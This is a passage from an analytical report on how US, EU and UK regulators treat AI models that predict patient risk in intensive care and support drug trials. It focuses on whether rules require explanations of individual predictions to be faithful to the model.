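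This leniency does not extend to intensive care. The FDA will still regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, or that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. TrajSurv comes close to the second description. A company could say that its tool was only for planning conversations with families and used readings several hours old. The description would then fit less well, but the tool would still analyse repeated measurements.

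Urgency also rules out independent review. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* shows that the 2022 guidance dealt with urgent decisions under the condition on recommendations. The FDA now deals with them mainly under the condition on independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Even a perfect explanation would therefore not exempt an alarm for sepsis or imminent death from regulation as a device.

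### A column-norm chart as the basis for review

If the decision is not urgent and the tool meets the other conditions, the company would still have to give clinicians enough information to judge the recommendation for themselves. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language what the tool is for, what inputs it uses, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. For each patient, the screen should show relevant information, including any missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

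One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and clinicians have time to consider its suggestions. The FDA still considers it a device because the company does not adequately disclose the inputs or describe the data, and because clinicians cannot tell which key variables influenced the recommendation.

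A column-norm chart should not count as filling that last gap, even though it lists variables. Column norms leave out the effect on risk, so a clinician who reviewed the chart would not be reviewing the basis for the prediction. The FDA also expects the basis to consist of information whose meaning the clinician can understand, and a distance in a latent space has no clinical meaning.

Risk contributions would be a better candidate, especially if the screen also marked features that staff had measured only once. Even then, the clinician could not check the model's reasoning against an outside source, because a neural CDE's predictions are not based on a published guideline. By contrast, one of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match published guidelines, which a doctor can look up.

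The guidance isn't binding, and companies may make independent review possible in other ways. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. Such tests could show that clinicians understand a chart even if the chart misrepresents the model.

### Selling the model as a device

Without the exemption, the company would generally need the FDA's authorisation before selling the tool. The FDA has authorised machine-learning software for similar purposes. In 2024, for example, it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis. It is unclear whether any authorised device uses a neural differential equation, because the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices omits the type of model and the published summaries of individual devices often describe the algorithm only in general terms.

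In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on its expectations for AI devices throughout a product's life. It recommends that companies describe the model and its data, test performance in relevant groups of patients, show that users can understand the information they receive, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it works.

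On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). In that guidance, the agency asked companies for evidence that a software output is associated with the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. Companies are still legally required to show that their devices are safe and effective, and the FDA's decision-support guidance still refers readers to the international version of the withdrawn document.

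In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its purpose, development, performance and, "when available, logic." A company can therefore follow them with a model whose logic nobody can explain, as long as it clearly communicates the other information.

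Retraining a model may also require the FDA's permission, which a company normally needs before it makes a significant change to a device. Congress has allowed companies to get this permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the company describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

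For TrajSurv, such a plan might allow yearly retraining if the C-index stays above 0.80 and calibration stays within a set limit. Neither condition covers the explanations, so a company that displays them should add a limit on how often they may change between versions.

### Disclosure inside health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers tools that come with the software hospitals use for patient records. It required companies with certified record software to provide a set of facts about these tools by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required facts, including the tool's developer and funding source, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to read the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

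These facts could help a hospital judge whether a model suits its patients. For example, a description of TrajSurv's training data would show that the MIMIC-III version was trained on data from one centre and had no input for dialysis. But the facts are the same for every patient, so they do not explain why one patient's risk is high.

ASTP/ONC, the federal office responsible for health information technology, has since proposed removing the model-card requirements. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would remove 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical utility among the office's reasons.

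That reason has some merit, since clinicians rarely have time to read a data sheet at the bedside. But the people most likely to use one decide whether a hospital should buy the tool, and they would lose a standard source of information. While the proposal was pending, Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised companies to keep their existing disclosures. Hospitals that rely on these disclosures should check whether the office has finalized the change.

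### Two sets of European rules

European law has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its output. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software intended to predict the course of a patient's disease is generally a device. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that predicts mortality in intensive care would probably be class IIb or III.

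An independent organisation called a notified body would have to assess the software before the company could sell it. The company would need a clinical evaluation showing that the prediction is clinically meaningful, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. The company would also have to keep collecting evidence once the software was on sale.

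The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body, because it classes them as high-risk AI systems. Most of the duties for such systems do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026.

| High-risk AI system | Original date | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
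| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, a company selling a tool like TrajSurv therefore has to meet the device rules but not yet the Act's high-risk requirements. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), those requirements were postponed so that standards and support would be ready first.

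The duties may also change before they apply. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* describes a new mechanism that lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where the rules for a product, such as a medical device, already contain similar ones. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change to the device rules, moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* has already moved machinery in this way, but the Commission must write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

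### Instructions and explanations under the AI Act

The Act's transparency duty mainly concerns instructions for use. A company must design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail, the inputs it needs and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups. They must also describe any features the system has that help explain its output.

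Instructions and explanations contain different kinds of information. Instructions for TrajSurv might state that its C-index was 0.803 in MIMIC-III and that its predictions may be too low for patients on dialysis. An explanation of one prediction might state that falling urea lowered the patient's log-risk by 0.2. For a patient on dialysis, the instructions would be more useful if the company had found the problem and the clinician remembered the warning.

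The EU AI Act does not expressly require medical devices to explain each prediction. Lawyers could argue that users cannot interpret an opaque model's output without an explanation, but a company could reply that a well-calibrated risk estimate with clear instructions is enough. The human oversight requirement is similarly open to argument. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when necessary. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one aid to interpreting the output.

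A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers the systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. If a hospital turned a patient away based on a triage system's output, the patient could therefore ask about the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Using a device such as TrajSurv in intensive care would not by itself give patients this right.

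European data protection law comes closer to requiring faithful explanations. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. An explanation that did not match the real calculation would fail that requirement. But the right covers decisions made solely by automated means, and in intensive care a clinician normally makes the final decision. The right might still apply if clinicians followed a model's score almost automatically, because the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when others rely on it heavily.

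### Britain's planned changes

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is preparing to change its rules. Many AI devices now reach British hospitals in Class I, the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products meet the rules. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports an independent commission's view that this leaves a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. Some of these products may need more oversight before use.

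The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025, and it reported a year later. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its main proposals. New AI models would first be used under close supervision and would get fuller authorisation once evidence showed that they work safely. The MHRA would monitor devices throughout their working lives, publish searchable safety information for patients, and have stronger enforcement powers.

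On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This does not change the law, so companies must still follow the existing device regulations. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This phase concerns the monitoring of devices after sale.

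Staged authorisation would suit a model like TrajSurv. A few hospitals could use the predicted risk under supervision while researchers tested the explanations without showing them to clinicians. The commission also recommends more transparency for people who use devices, which could include information on how reliable the explanations are. In workshops with 78 members of the public, however, accuracy was the top priority and human oversight was a critical condition. British patients may therefore care more about whether a prediction is right and whether a doctor checks it than about a chart explaining it.

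### Models as evidence for new drugs

TDNODE would meet different rules, because a drug company would use it to analyse a trial rather than to guide one patient's care. In a draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA proposed seven steps for showing that an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug. The company

1. states the question it wants to answer;
2. defines the model's role in answering it;
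3. assesses the risk of relying on the model;
4. plans how to test the model's credibility;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results, including any departures from the plan;
7. decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company uses TDNODE to predict survival from early changes in tumour size, to help it choose between two doses of a lung cancer drug for a large trial. The model has little influence if its prediction only supports clear results on side effects and tumour response. But if the company chooses the dose from the prediction alone, a wrong dose could harm hundreds of patients, and the company would need much stronger evidence.

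The evidence should also match the claim. If the company needs only a survival prediction, it should test TDNODE on another trial and check that the model's accuracy does not come from the length of follow-up. If the company also uses the model's numbers to argue that the higher dose is better because it slows tumour growth, it would have to show that those numbers measure growth. It would then need to establish whether the program multiplies or divides by follow-up time.

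If the evidence is insufficient, the company can add data from other sources, reduce the model's role, test the model more rigorously or change it. This approach is more useful than a general demand for explainability because it makes the company test any explanation that a decision depends on.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, pays more attention to explanations. In its 2024 paper on AI, the agency prefers interpretable models and recommends methods such as SHAP and LIME when a company uses an opaque model. Since LIME did badly in some of the faithfulness tests described earlier, a company could follow this advice and still submit an explanation that misdescribes its model.

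In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. The agencies call for a clear role for the model, good records of its data, testing in proportion to the risk, and monitoring over time. They also ask developers to consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance. The principles are brief and don't specify a method or pass mark for any of these.

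### Whether any regulator asks for proof of faithfulness

Regulators ask for a good deal of evidence about predictions and much less about explanations.

| Rules | Main evidence | Role of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Account of the inputs, data and validation | Clinicians must be able to review the basis |
| US device rules | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Companies should communicate the logic when available |
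| EU device rules and AI Act | Clinical evaluation, with the Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| UK device rules | Conformity with device law, with closer monitoring planned | The commission recommends more transparency for users |
| FDA and EMA guidance on drugs | Credibility in proportion to the risk of the decision | The EMA recommends explanation methods for opaque models |

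None of these rules expressly requires a company to prove that an explanation is faithful, for example by removing the highest-ranked readings or scrambling the model's weights. The American exemption comes closest to implying this requirement, because clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and they cannot do so if the screen shows a false one. But the FDA's guidance on the exemption recommends no test that would detect a false basis.

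A company's own claims could still create such a duty. American law prohibits false or misleading device labelling, and EU rules prohibit misleading claims about what a device does. The label "features that most affect the model's internal state" may correctly describe a chart of column norms, but column norms cannot support the label "why this patient is at high risk". A regulator could reasonably ask a company that used the second label for evidence.
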